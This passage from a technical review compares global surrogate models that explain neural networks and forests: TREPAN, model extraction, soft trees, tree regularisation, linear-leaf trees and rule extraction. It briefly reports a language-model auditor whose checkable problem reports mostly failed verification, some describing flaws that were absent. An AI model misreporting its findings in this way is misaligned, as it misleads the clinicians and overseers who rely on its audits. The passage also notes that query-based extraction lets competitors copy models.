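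TREPAN can partly remedy this problem by re-estimating each variable's distribution at deeper nodes from the training examples that reach them, which captures some dependencies between variables. In Craven's tests, this made almost no difference to fidelity. Querying the network with real but unlabelled records, such as a bank's archived applications, avoids the problem altogether.

Current tools often build global trees without artificial inputs. The procedure in *ReasonX* labels only existing records. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) applies the same basic approach to random forests, calling it "oracle coaching", and compares it with choosing one representative tree from the forest or building a new one. For local surrogates, *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* uses artificial points even to measure fidelity, which brings back the problem of impossible inputs.

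### Fresh samples from a fitted distribution

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) samples anew at each split, as TREPAN does, but uses a richer model of the inputs. It models the training data as a mixture of groups, each with its own normal distribution for every variable. Variables are independent within a group but can be related across the whole population because the groups differ.

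Suppose a bank's applicants fall into two equal groups, with average incomes of 30 and 60 and a standard deviation of 10 in each. About 2% of the first group and 84% of the second reach a node that requires an income above 50. The algorithm therefore draws 97% of its new applicants at that node from the second group, and their debts follow that group's pattern. TREPAN without local re-estimation would draw their debts from the whole population.

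This method also avoids the wasted draws of an older algorithm by Breiman and Shang, which samples inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that don't reach the node. At a node that one input in 32 reaches, that algorithm draws about 32 inputs for every one it keeps.

Bastani and colleagues proved that their tree settles down as the number of samples grows. Let $T^*$ be the tree that the same greedy procedure would build with unlimited samples, and $\hat T$ the tree it builds with $n$ samples at each step. For every $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero, some $n$ is large enough that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

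$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal P}\big[\hat T(x) = T^*(x)\big] \ge 1-\epsilon .$$

The proof assumes that the distribution $\mathcal P$ has a continuous, bounded density on a bounded range and that no two splits tie for best. It gives no formula for $n$. The limit $T^*$ is the greedy tree, not the network. If the network's boundary is a slanted line, a small $T^*$ approximates it with a coarse staircase, and more samples only make the positions of the steps more accurate. Also, $\hat T$ is close to $T^*$ on the fitted distribution, which may differ from the real one. Vidal and Ferry point to a way past the greedy limit, which is to give a black box's outputs, in place of true labels, to solvers that search for the best tree of a given size.

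On each of twelve further combinations of dataset and model, the extracted trees were closer to the black box than ordinary CART trees. The $F_1$ score, which combines precision and recall, rose only from 0.967 to 0.970 for a forest that classifies skin diseases, but from 0.818 to 0.900 for one trained on 97 prostate cancer patients. The datasets had at most 569 records, and extra labels should help most on small datasets.

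The trees were also more stable, though they still varied considerably between runs. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from one diabetes model and counted how often nodes in the same position had the same test. With 2,000 samples per step, 52% matched, compared with 22% for Breiman and Shang's algorithm. With 20,000 samples, the figures were 67% and 25%.

### Can people use the extracted tree?

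Bastani and colleagues recruited 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. The students answered five questions about the diabetes model, using both a tree with 31 nodes and a shorter list of if-then rules. One of these questions asked which patients a stop-smoking programme should target. The students also answered three questions about a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, using a tree with 15 nodes and a set of rules.

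For diabetes, answers based on the tree were more accurate than those based on the list (p = 0.02). For the controller, the difference was not statistically significant. The largest reported gap was on a question about which parts of the explanation applied to patients taking arthritis medication. With the tree, 91% answered it correctly, compared with 65% with the list. The researchers had to adapt the wording and answer options to each format, so some of the gap may come from differences between the questions.

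Unlike the studies of MUSE, this one also compared the correct readings with the black box's answers. On the four diabetes questions where this was possible, the tree's answer matched the forest's every time, and the list's answer matched the forest's three times. Four questions are too few to say much about fidelity in general.

The most useful result came from reading the tree with a physician. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree predicted low risk for those with any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. The physician suggested that these patients had at least seen a doctor, who might have advised them on preventing diabetes. Consistent with this, patients in that group with no previous visits had a higher risk than those with one. A hospital that relied on the forest might therefore have withdrawn help from patients who needed it. None of these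 diagnoses was among the forest's 40 most important variables, because the effect exists only within that group. But the forest predicted diabetes poorly, with an $F_1$ score of 0.24, so the tree was mainly useful here for exposing a flaw.

### Queries in 2025 and 2026

In computer security, "model extraction" means copying someone else's model through its interface. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) describes an attack that reconstructs tree-like models exactly. The attack starts with the whole input space as one region and refines it with each query, so the attacker has a usable tree at every stage. The number of queries depends on the target model. For example, a model that colours a ten-by-ten chessboard requires at least 100 queries, one per square. If a company sells predictions, the query access that lets an auditor build a faithful tree also lets a competitor copy the model.

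Researchers also extract trees from networks that choose actions. *Active Feature Acquisition for Cost-Efficient Temporal Prediction with Reduced Participant Burden* (2026) starts with a neural network that selects which measurements to collect from study participants. Its method, TREACT, distils the network into one shallow tree for each measurement period. Researchers can write these trees into a study protocol, amend them and follow them by hand.

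A language model can now choose the queries itself. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a tool that returned only the predictions of a stroke model. Over a median of 12 tool calls, it wrote a formula that imitated the model. Across 32 models, the formulas reached an average $R^2$ of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a standard statistical surrogate, but they were harder to read, with a median of 128 terms against the surrogate's 42. Neural networks were the hardest to imitate, with an $R^2$ of 0.941. When Liu and Yang repeated the audit on two of these small networks with the weights available, $R^2$ rose only from 0.947 to 0.951, so queries alone reproduced the networks' outputs almost as well.

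Liu and Yang had planted a flaw in 24 of the models, such as a risk factor with its effect reversed. The language model found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. But of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check, mostly because the irregularities were real but too small to count, and 15% were not in the model at all. A script written with these kinds of flaw in mind found all 24.

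### Soft decision trees

TREPAN and model extraction choose hard splits one at a time. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, replaced them with splits that have probabilities and trained the whole tree at once. At node $i$, an input $x$ goes right with probability

$$p_i(x) = \sigma\big(\beta(x \cdot w_i + b_i)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights $w_i$ cover all the variables, so this is an oblique split with a blurred edge, and a larger $\beta$ makes the edge sharper. Each leaf holds fixed class probabilities. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path.

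A tree with one node might have a left leaf that gives "repay" a probability of 0.2 and a right leaf that gives it 0.9. If an applicant goes right with probability 0.51, averaging over the leaves gives 0.51 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.2 ≈ 0.56. If a slightly lower income reduces 0.51 to 0.49, the average falls only to 0.54. If the tree uses only the more probable leaf, its output drops from 0.9 to 0.2. Frosst and Hinton found averaging slightly more accurate but used the more probable leaf, so that an explanation would involve only one path rather than every node in the tree.

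Soft splits are easier to train than hard ones. Moving a hard threshold slightly often changes no predictions, so the algorithm can't tell which direction is better. With a soft split, any small change in the weights affects the output, so gradient descent, the usual way to train networks, can adjust all the splits together. Unlike in a greedy tree, an early split can still improve once later ones exist. However, some nodes sent nearly every input the same way and stopped learning. Frosst and Hinton therefore added a penalty for uneven use of the two branches and halved its strength at each level down the tree.

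| Data | Soft tree trained on true labels | Soft tree trained with a network's help | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect Four positions | 78.63% | 80.60% | – |
| Attributes of printed letters | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% (several networks) |

Using the network's predictions in training closed about half the accuracy gap for digits but only a sixth for letters. The digit tree is not strictly a surrogate, because its training targets mixed the network's predictions with the true labels. The paper doesn't report how often the trees agree with the networks, but the accuracies imply a fidelity between 96.0% and 97.6% for digits and between 76.9% and 85.1% for letters. Frosst and Hinton had a different aim, proposing to use the tree in place of the network.

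The soft tree loses the short tests on named features. Each node has a weight for every pixel, and a digit image has 784 pixels, so one path through a tree of depth eight involves 8 × 784 = 6,272 weights. A reader can view a node's weights as a picture when the inputs are images, but not when they are rows in a table of bank data. For example, one node that separates 3 from 8 responds to the two areas where extra strokes would close a 3 into an 8.

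Later work tries to recover simple tests after training. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) uses the same kind of weight penalty as sparse oblique trees, then converts the soft splits into hard ones. A node left with one relevant variable becomes an ordinary test on that variable. The method also prunes paths whose conditions contradict each other.

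### Training the network to suit a small tree

If a small tree fits a network badly, another option is to change the network. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, added a penalty to the network's training objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_n \mathcal{L}\big(y_n, f(x_n;\theta)\big) + \lambda\,\Omega(\theta).$$

The first part is the usual prediction error for a network with weights $\theta$. To find $\Omega(\theta)$, the method fits a tree to the network's current predictions and averages the number of tests each input goes through. In the three-leaf tree for the ten borrowers, four borrowers go through one test and six go through two, so the average is 1.6. A larger $\lambda$ pushes training towards networks that a shorter tree can imitate.

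Fitting a tree gives no gradient, so Wu and colleagues trained a second, small network to estimate the tree's average path length from the first network's weights. In a test on artificial sequences, the penalised network ranked cases well (an AUC near 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the tree fitted to it used about ten tests per input. Networks with the usual penalties on weight size ranked cases as well only when their trees used more than 25 tests per input.

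Across twelve prediction tasks, the trees agreed with the penalised networks on 81% to 93% of test examples. Agreement was lowest for predicting deaths in hospital among patients with sepsis. A clinician noticed that the tree for this task predicted high mortality for some young patients with no organ failure. Wu and colleagues treat this as a clue about what the network learned, but the pattern could also belong to the tree alone, because the tree and network disagree on about one prediction in five for this task. Querying the network about such patients would show whether it makes the same predictions.

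One tree for all patients may be too crude. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) divides the inputs into regions in advance, for instance by how ill patients are, and requires a small tree in each. Penalising the sum of the path lengths made some regions trivially simple while others stayed complex, so the method concentrates the penalty on the most complex regions.

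On a toy problem with few, noisy training points, the regional penalty raised test accuracy from 83% to 93%, while a single global tree penalty reached only 85%. Fidelity averaged 89% over six datasets. The researchers regard perfect fidelity as undesirable because the network should be able to depart from the tree on difficult examples. That is reasonable for accuracy, but it makes the explanation most likely to fail on those difficult examples, where a doctor would most want one.

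A stronger penalty brings fidelity close to 100% but lowers accuracy. At the highest strengths, the networks performed about as well as ordinary trees fitted to each region, which leaves little reason to use a network. Training also takes longer. On the intensive care data, a pass through the training data took 2.4 seconds with a standard penalty, while one update of the path-length estimators took about 46 seconds for five regions. The estimators don't need updating on every pass, however.

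### Explaining a model or changing it

TREPAN explains a network without changing it, whereas tree regularisation produces a different network and explains that one. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) defend this change in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*. They argue that ordinary training gives a network no incentive to be simple, so a small tree fitted afterwards must oversimplify it. They add that because many networks predict a given dataset about equally well, a developer might as well choose one that people can follow.

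The argument is convincing for a model that nobody has used yet. It doesn't help an applicant whom the old network has already refused, because the new network may reach a different decision, or the same one for different reasons. A developer can at least calculate a minimum for how often the tree agrees with the old network. If the tree agrees with the new network on 89% of cases and the new network agrees with the old one on 95%, the tree must agree with the old one on at least 84%. A TREPAN tree fitted directly to the old network might agree with it more often than that, and would be a fairer account of its past decisions.

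Two methods from 2026 go further and start with the tree. In *Editable XAI* (2026), a user writes a decision tree and the system converts it exactly into a network, but converting a trained network back to a tree is still approximate. *TreePIN²* (2026) uses a tree's splits to set a network's initial weights. Each split becomes a pair of soft responses that add up to one, and ReLU neurons combine the conditions on a path as the earlier neuron did for "a and b". Two responses of 0.9 give 0.8, and a third response of 0.9 lowers the result to 0.7. Training can then change all these weights, so the original tree describes the network before training, and we need a new fidelity test to measure how well it describes the trained network.

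## Which global surrogate should be used?

Global surrogates differ in the space they divide, the access to the network they need and the questions they are suited to. The last row of the table covers trees that have a small linear formula in each leaf instead of a fixed prediction.

| Method | What it partitions | Access needed | What a test checks | What the reported score measures | Typical size | Question it can answer |
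|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeView | Hidden activations | Activations | Cluster label for a group of neurons | Accuracy on true labels | Not stated | Which groups of neurons rule out which classes? |
| Cluster paths | Activations of several layers | Activations | Nearest cluster centre | Agreement between the network and a forest fitted to the paths | 24 to 800,000 possible paths | Which inputs does the network process alike? |
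| Sparse oblique trees | Activations of one layer | Activations | Weighted sum of activations | Error on true labels | 27 nodes for digits, 31 or 39 for photographs | Which neurons separate which classes? |
| RENTT | Input space | Weights | Weighted sum of inputs | Equality with the network on the data used for pruning | 39 to 7.6 million nodes | Which exact formula does the network apply to this input? |
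| TREPAN | Input space | Queries | At least *m* of *n* conditions on inputs | Agreement on real test examples | 9 to 12 internal nodes | Which combinations of inputs lead to each class? |
| Model extraction | Input space | Queries | One input variable | Closeness to the black box on test data | 15 to 31 nodes | Which thresholds change the answer? |
| MUSE | Input space, with gaps and overlaps | Queries | Conditions on inputs | Agreement on the data | Up to 20 rules | How does the model treat a group that the user names? |
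| Trees with linear leaves | Input space | Queries | One input variable | $R^2$ against the black box's outputs | 2 to 20 leaves | Where does a variable's effect change? |

We can't rank the methods by their scores, because TREPAN's 94% on heart disease and the 90% for cluster paths on hair colour come from different networks and data, and the sparse oblique trees have no agreement rate. A fair ranking needs several surrogates of the same black box, evaluated on the same inputs and with similar size limits. Two benchmark studies come close to this, but only for surrogates that test the raw inputs.

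### Trees with a linear formula in each leaf

An ordinary surrogate tree returns one value for each leaf, so it needs many leaves to approximate an output that rises steadily. A leaf with a linear formula can approximate the whole rise, so the tree only has to split between inputs that need different formulas.

Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, tested such trees on a function that shows the difference well. Three variables take values spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the output is

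$$f(x) = x_1 + 4x_2 + 3x_2x_3 .$$

Raising $x_2$ by one raises the output by $4 + 3x_3$, so the effect of $x_2$ ranges from 1 to 7. The three terms contribute 1/3, 16/3 and 1 to the variance of the output, a total of 20/3. With constant leaves, the best single split is at $x_2 = 0$, and it gives an $R^2$ of 0.60. A single linear formula with no split at all reaches 0.85, since it misses only the product term. A split at $x_3 = 0$ with a formula on each side removes three quarters of what was missing and brings $R^2$ to 0.96. With $k$ equal slices, the result is

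$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{0.15}{k^2}.$$

The tree never becomes exact, because the effect of $x_2$ changes continuously and the tree can only change it in steps. But two linear leaves already do much better than two constant ones.

Herbinger and colleagues compared four algorithms that build these trees:

- **SLIM** tries every cut on every variable. For each one, it fits a formula on both sides and adds up the squared errors, then keeps the cut with the lowest total. This is slow, and it can favour variables that offer many possible cuts.
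- **GUIDE** fits one formula to all the inputs in a node and records whether it predicts too high or too low for each of them. It tests which variable, or which pair of variables, is most strongly associated with the direction of the error, and then looks for a cut.
- **MOB** tests whether the formula's coefficients stay stable as a variable increases. It picks the variable with the strongest evidence of instability, then searches for the cut on that variable with the lowest error.
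- **CTree** also tests for instability, but with a test that detects gradual changes better and abrupt ones worse than MOB's. It uses a second test to choose the cut.

In symbols, SLIM looks for the variable $j$ and threshold $t$ that solve

$$\min_{j,\,t}\;\Big[\min_{\theta}\sum_{x_j \le t}\big(f(x)-\theta\cdot x\big)^2 + \min_{\theta'}\sum_{x_j > t}\big(f(x)-\theta'\cdot x\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the coefficients on the two sides, each with a constant included.

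SLIM and GUIDE stopped splitting when the best cut would reduce the error by less than a set fraction $\gamma$, while MOB and CTree stopped when no variable passed a significance test at level $\alpha$.

### Three simulated scenarios

The first scenario used the function above, which has a smooth interaction. In the second, the effect of $x_2$ was −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on a yes-or-no variable and on whether $x_1$ was above its average. A tree with four leaves, each with a linear formula, can therefore reproduce the second function exactly. The third scenario mixed smooth interactions with subgroups.

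In each of 100 repetitions, Herbinger and colleagues fitted the surrogates to 1,000 inputs and tested them on 500 others. The results below are for a black box made of boosted trees, with $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ both at 0.05. $R^2$ measures how closely the surrogate matches the black box on the test inputs.

| Algorithm | Smooth: leaves | Smooth: $R^2$ | Subgroups: leaves | Subgroups: $R^2$ | Mixed: leaves | Mixed: $R^2$ |
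|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 14.3 | 0.991 | 4.0 | 0.987 | 14.8 | 0.976 |
| GUIDE | 14.2 | 0.991 | 4.0 | 0.987 | 14.5 | 0.976 |
| MOB | 12.9 | 0.991 | 14.6 | 0.977 | 14.9 | 0.975 |
| CTree | 14.1 | 0.990 | 13.5 | 0.956 | 15.1 | 0.974 |

The four algorithms differ clearly only in the subgroup scenario. There, SLIM and GUIDE found the four regions every time. MOB made 86% of its splits on $x_2$ and CTree 98%, although splitting on $x_2$ does not separate groups in which $x_2$ has effects of opposite signs. In the other two scenarios, the algorithms were nearly tied, possibly in part because every leaf had to hold at least 50 of the 1,000 inputs and no tree could have more than 20 leaves.

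SLIM's results depended heavily on $\gamma$. With $\gamma$ at 0.15, it stopped at two leaves in the subgroup scenario, and its $R^2$ was only 0.83. In the smooth scenario, lowering $\gamma$ from 0.15 to 0.05 took SLIM from 2.3 leaves to 14.3, whereas raising $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 0.05 took MOB only from 10.9 to 12.9. MOB and CTree also tended to divide the inputs more consistently across repetitions when interactions were smooth. Herbinger and colleagues therefore recommend SLIM or GUIDE for finding subgroups, and MOB or CTree for smooth interactions. They add that a tree may be the wrong choice for smooth interactions. In the smooth scenario, a single product term would have replaced fourteen leaves.

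Counting leaves also flatters these trees. Four leaves with three variables contain 16 coefficients, which is manageable. With 30 variables, they would contain 124.

Curved effects also make trees with linear leaves larger. On a function with squares and logarithms, SLIM with linear leaves needed about 20 leaves on average, and 61% of its splits only dealt with the curvature of single variables. With smooth curves instead of straight lines, it reached an $R^2$ of 0.93 with about two leaves, but the reader then has to interpret plotted curves instead of coefficients.

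### Twelve ways to explain a random forest

*Interpreting Random Forests*, published in November 2026, is a much broader comparison of 12 methods on 11 simulated settings and 67 real datasets, 28 with numerical outcomes and 39 with classes. The black box was always a random forest of 500 trees. Most of the surrogate trees had to keep at least a tenth of the training data in every leaf, so they could have at most ten leaves.

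The researchers measured how closely the surrogate's predictions matched the forest's on test data, using the typical size of the difference for numerical predictions and the share of mismatches for classes. They also measured structural similarity, based on the share of variables used by either the surrogate or the forest's individual trees, but not both. For complexity, they counted splits, rule conditions or coefficients.

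| Method | What it produces | Usable on a neural network? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | A tree with linear leaves | Yes | Closest predictions on 23 of 28 regression datasets |
| Linear model | One formula for all inputs | Yes | Among the closest three on 14 of 28, but ahead of SLIM on only 3 |
| inTrees | An ordered list of rules from the forest's own trees | No | Best average rank for agreement on the 39 classification datasets |
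| CTree | A tree with constant leaves | Yes | Second in classification |
| Ordinary surrogate tree | A tree with constant leaves | Yes | Third in classification |
| ART | A new tree built to resemble the forest's trees | No | Most compact, with 2 to 5 decisions in the simulations |
| MRT | The most typical tree in the forest | No | Most similar to the forest in the variables used |

SLIM's lead in regression is consistent with the advantage of linear leaves. MOB and CTree stored constants in this study, so they approximated every slope with steps. GUIDE kept its linear formulas and was among the closest three on 12 of the 14 datasets where the linear model did well, often without making any split. However, the main results are ranks, so they don't show how large SLIM's lead is. A method that is slightly closer on 23 datasets gets the same ranks as one that is much closer.

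The classification results did not include SLIM, GUIDE, MOB or the linear model. inTrees did best overall, even though it assigns its rules' predictions from the true outcomes rather than the forest's predictions. It did best on the smallest datasets and those with the most variables, while CTree did best on those with the fewest variables and the ordinary surrogate tree on the largest datasets. But inTrees agreed poorly with the forest in two simulations with ten classes. In the noisier one, the closest match to the forest was a reference tree that the researchers had fitted to the true labels without using the forest.

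ART used only three or four decisions in the regression simulations, where most other trees and rule lists stayed below ten, but its predictions were generally further from the forest's. MRT could be too large, reaching 671 decisions in one simulation, because it takes a tree from the forest without pruning it.

The methods that best matched the forest's predictions did not always best match the variables it used. In the simulations with linear effects, the linear model's predictions were similar to the forest's, but it used a noticeably different set of variables. On a task where the answer depended on whether exactly one of two variables was "on", RuleFit had the closest predictions but low structural similarity. MRT matched the forest's variables best in two regression simulations where its predictions were furthest from the forest's. It ranks high on structural similarity partly because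 it selects the tree whose splitting variables are most typical of the forest, which is close to what structural similarity measures.

Missing results make some ranks less reliable. A rule method called node harvest did well in the regression simulations but returned results for only 13 of the 28 real regression datasets. ART exceeded the 24-hour limit on every attempt for two large datasets.

None of these black boxes was a neural network, so the results don't directly show how well the surrogates would work on deep networks. There is a fairly good argument for SLIM. A ReLU network is linear within each of its regions, so a tree with linear formulas should suit it at least as well as it suits a forest, whose output changes in steps. But the borders between a network's regions are slanted, and a deep network may have far more regions than a short tree can separate. inTrees, ART and MRT can't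 be used on a network because they take their rules or splits from the black box's own trees, and a network has none. In classification, that leaves CTree and the ordinary surrogate tree as the best-supported options.

### Formulas written by a language model

In Liu and Yang's November 2026 audit, a language model wrote formulas to imitate 32 stroke models, including neural networks. Each formula could contain linear terms, products of two variables, and hinge terms such as $\max(\text{age} - 75,\, 0)$, which are zero up to a threshold and then rise. The audit compared these formulas with an analyst's surrogate, fitted by least squares with smooth curves for three variables.

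Liu and Yang measured the average gap between surrogate and model in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a predicted risk $p$. The gap was 0.126 for the language model and 0.186 for the analyst. If the model gave a patient a 50% risk, a surrogate that was 0.126 too high would give about 53%, and one that was 0.186 too high would give about 55%.

| Model being explained | Language model's gap | Analyst's gap |
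|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.010 | 0.077 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.085 | 0.155 |
| Boosted trees | 0.141 | 0.209 |
| Neural network | 0.269 | 0.302 |
| All 32 models | 0.126 | 0.186 |

Both surrogates were least faithful to the neural networks, and the language model's advantage there was only half as large as for the other kinds of model. Liu and Yang had expected the boosted trees to be the hardest to describe. The neural networks were small, with one or two hidden layers of 8 to 32 neurons, so the result gives little reason to expect a ranking based on forests to hold for deep networks.

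The comparison with the analyst is also uneven because the language model's formulas were much longer. A typical one had 128 terms, about 25 of them products, while the analyst's surrogate had only two products. A longer surrogate from the analyst might have closed much of the gap. Liu and Yang describe the long formulas as something to test and say a clinician could not read them at a glance.

### Hidden features or raw inputs?

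Nobody appears to have directly compared a tree built on hidden features with a tree built on the inputs, both fitted to the same network's outputs under the same size limit. TreeView's demonstration did not include a surrogate built on the raw inputs, and neither benchmark study included a method that uses activations.

The nearest experiment concerns rules extracted by way of the hidden layers. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduced ECLAIRE, a method that fits rules for each hidden layer to predict the network's answer from the activations, such as "if neuron 1 is above 2 and neuron 3 is at most 1, approve". It then fits rules that predict from the raw inputs when that condition holds, and substitutes them for it. The final rules therefore mention only input variables, such as income and debt, and they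 vote on the answer. The comparison method used the same rule learner, C5.0, but fitted it directly to the inputs and the network's answers.

| Task | Fidelity with hidden layers | Rules | Fidelity from inputs only | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (artificial) | 91.4% | 87 | 53.0% | 1 |
| Breast cancer, receptor type | 94.7% | 48 | 93.0% | 22 |
| Breast cancer, tumour type | 89.4% | 30 | 89.3% | 13 |
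| MAGIC (particle physics) | 87.4% | 396 | 85.4% | 58 |
| MiniBooNE (particle physics) | 94.6% | 1,485 | 94.1% | 151 |
| Printed letters | 55.7% | 1,219 | 60.3% | 468 |

On the four real tasks with two classes or one dominant class, the hidden layers added between 0.1 and 2 percentage points of fidelity but produced two to ten times as many rules. On the letters task, they lowered fidelity. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues let ECLAIRE treat the raw inputs as one more layer, fidelity on letters rose to 64.7%, but with 1,842 rules. The tumour-type results are weak evidence about either method, because one class makes up 91.3% of that dataset and a surrogate that always predicted that class might have scored about as well.

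The difference is large only on XOR, where the label is 1 if exactly one of two variables is above 0.5, and eight other variables are irrelevant. Splitting on either relevant variable alone leaves both sides evenly mixed, so the impurity doesn't fall and a greedy algorithm finds no useful first split. C5.0 returned a single rule with no conditions. The network had already combined the two variables in its hidden layers, where single activations were informative.

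ECLAIRE's advantage on XOR seems to come from a weakness of greedy splitting, which a better search over the inputs can also overcome. *CGXplain* (2023) compares versions of a different rule learner with and without rules from the hidden layers, and on XOR both versions arrived at the same rules. In the same paper, the hidden layers did add relatively more fidelity on tasks where the network itself made more errors.

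A surrogate can also be built using the network's weights. *NN2Rules* (2022) decomposes a network completely into a list of rules, with 100% fidelity. A shortened version of the list had higher fidelity than both a decision tree and TREPAN on most of the datasets tested. These rules again refer to inputs, so the result is about the effect of having access to the network, not about which feature space the reader has to interpret.

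Hada and colleagues informally compare a tree that tests hidden features with one that tests raw pixels, using handwritten digits. The best tree their algorithm had built on the pixels had 75 nodes and a test error of 5.69%, while the tree built on LeNet5's activations had 27 nodes and a test error of 1.67%. Both errors are measured against the true labels, and the pixel tree did not imitate any network. The smaller tree also has a large advantage, because LeNet5's first four layers do most of the processing and remain unexplained.

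The type of test a tree uses may matter as much as the space it is built in. On VGG16's activations, an ordinary CART tree had 1,381 nodes and an error of 21.2%, making it far larger and less accurate than the oblique tree. The same was true on the clothing data. A poor result from an ordinary tree on hidden features therefore doesn't show that the features are uninformative.

### Matching the method to the purpose

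A simple model fitted to the true labels is the first thing to try. In the stroke study, logistic regressions ranked patients by risk as well as the neural networks did. The regressions had a C statistic of 0.794 for both outcomes, while the networks had 0.791 and 0.789 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A hospital choosing among these models could use the regressions and would not need a surrogate.

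If the network is already in use, or clearly predicts better, the choice depends on what the reader needs to know.

To explain how a numerical output depends on the inputs, the first surrogate to try is a single linear formula. Eshbaugh calls its $R^2$ against the network the linearity score. If the score is high, the formula's coefficients are the easiest explanation to read. If SLIM scores much higher, its splits show where the coefficients change. Several values of $\gamma$ are worth trying, given how much they altered the simulated trees.

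If the goal is to learn which inputs lead to which class, an ordinary tree or CTree fitted to the network's predictions is quick and has the best support among methods that work on any model. TREPAN or model extraction makes more sense when records are scarce and querying the network takes little compute, provided the artificial inputs are realistic. If the tree finds no useful first split, the cause may be an interaction like XOR, which a method with a less greedy search or access to the hidden layers may find.

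MUSE is useful for examining how the model treats one group, because it lets the user choose the variables that define that group. A tree might spread the same people over many leaves.

When the question is what the hidden layers contribute, sparse oblique trees are the strongest option for a developer, who can alter the selected activations and see whether the network responds as the tree predicts. Cluster paths are suited to finding unexpected groups of images. TreeView's display of rejected classes is easier to read than either, but its users should first measure how often the tree agrees with the network.

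Only an exact conversion such as RENTT can show **exactly what the network computes for a given input**. The formula it gives for that input is valid only in one region of the input space.

A formula written by a language model can be a useful surrogate for checking whether a model behind an interface has faults, because a program can search the formula for suspicious effects and then check each one with further queries to the model. At 128 terms, the formula is a poor choice for explaining a decision to a patient.

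## Does a high-fidelity tree show how the network decides?

Fidelity measures how closely a tree's outputs match the network's. People usually read the tree to learn which variables the network relies on and what would have to change for its decision to change. Two models can agree on almost every output and still differ on both points.

### Two variables that nearly always agree

Suppose a bank's network refuses every applicant from certain postcodes and uses no other information. For 99% of applicants in the bank's records, living in one of those postcodes and having an income of 31 or less are either both true or both false. A tree whose only test is "income ≤ 31" then has a fidelity of 99%. A refused applicant who reads it will wrongly conclude that a higher income would have helped. If richer people later move into those postcodes and the two conditions match for only 70% of applicants,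 the tree's fidelity falls to 70%, although neither the tree nor the network has changed.

A tree algorithm given both variables should choose the postcode, which matches the network perfectly. But the analyst may have left postcodes out of the tree's data, or the sample may not include anyone for whom the two variables differ. With 100 applicants, there is a 37% chance that the sample includes no such person. Both cuts would then reduce the impurity equally, and the algorithm would break the tie arbitrarily.

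Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, use the extreme case, in which two variables are always equal, to prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can name the wrong variable. The black box tests one variable and the explanation tests the other, so their outputs always match.

Artificial inputs can show which of two related variables a network uses. If the analyst draws income and postcode independently, with each condition true half the time, the income tree agrees with the network on only 50% of the artificial applicants. TREPAN's independent draws lowered its fidelity on the telephone data because they produced combinations of values that never occur. But the analyst needs such combinations to tell related variables apart, so it makes sense to measure fidelity on realistic inputs and to include unrealistic ones when testing which variables the network uses.

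Another check compares the variables that the two models use. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) says the usual way to do this for any type of model is to compare how the two models rank the variables by importance. This would reveal the problem with the income tree, provided the rankings are accurate, but it would miss a tree that relies on the same variables as the network and combines them differently.

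### When a clustered network meets new inputs

A tree built on hidden clusters depends on which activations the analyst clustered. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the inputs change. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on 200,000 sequences of brackets. The sequences used 20 kinds of bracket, nested at most ten deep, and the model had to predict which closing bracket comes next.

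To do this, the model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Its second layer represents the current position by a list of 32 numbers, called a query, and compares it with a similar list, called a key, for each earlier position. The positions whose keys best match the query have the most influence on the prediction.

Friedman and colleagues collected keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences and simplified them in two ways. They used k-means to replace each key and query with the nearest cluster centre, and singular value decomposition (SVD) to keep only the few directions in which the keys and queries vary most. They then ran the rest of the model unchanged and counted how often its prediction stayed the same.

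On new sequences with familiar nesting patterns, keeping four of the 32 dimensions was enough for the simplified model to agree with the original almost 100% of the time. On nesting patterns absent from training, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Agreement also fell on brackets nested more deeply than in training, which the original got right about 75% of the time. Simplifying with clustering instead of SVD gave similar results. Anyone who had tested the simplified model only on familiar patterns would have underestimated what the network could do.

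The clusters may explain this. With 16 clusters, most corresponded roughly to one nesting depth, but some mixed depths that were two apart. The activations differ clearly between odd and even depths, but less between depths such as four and six. The coarse groups were good enough for familiar sequences, but the model needed the finer differences for new ones. Also, no cluster centre came from a bracket more than ten deep, so the centre nearest to a deeper bracket always came from a shallower one.

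A simplified model can also make a network look more reliable than it is. When Friedman and colleagues let only the single best-matching position influence the prediction, the simplified model agreed with the original except at greater depths, where it was slightly more accurate.

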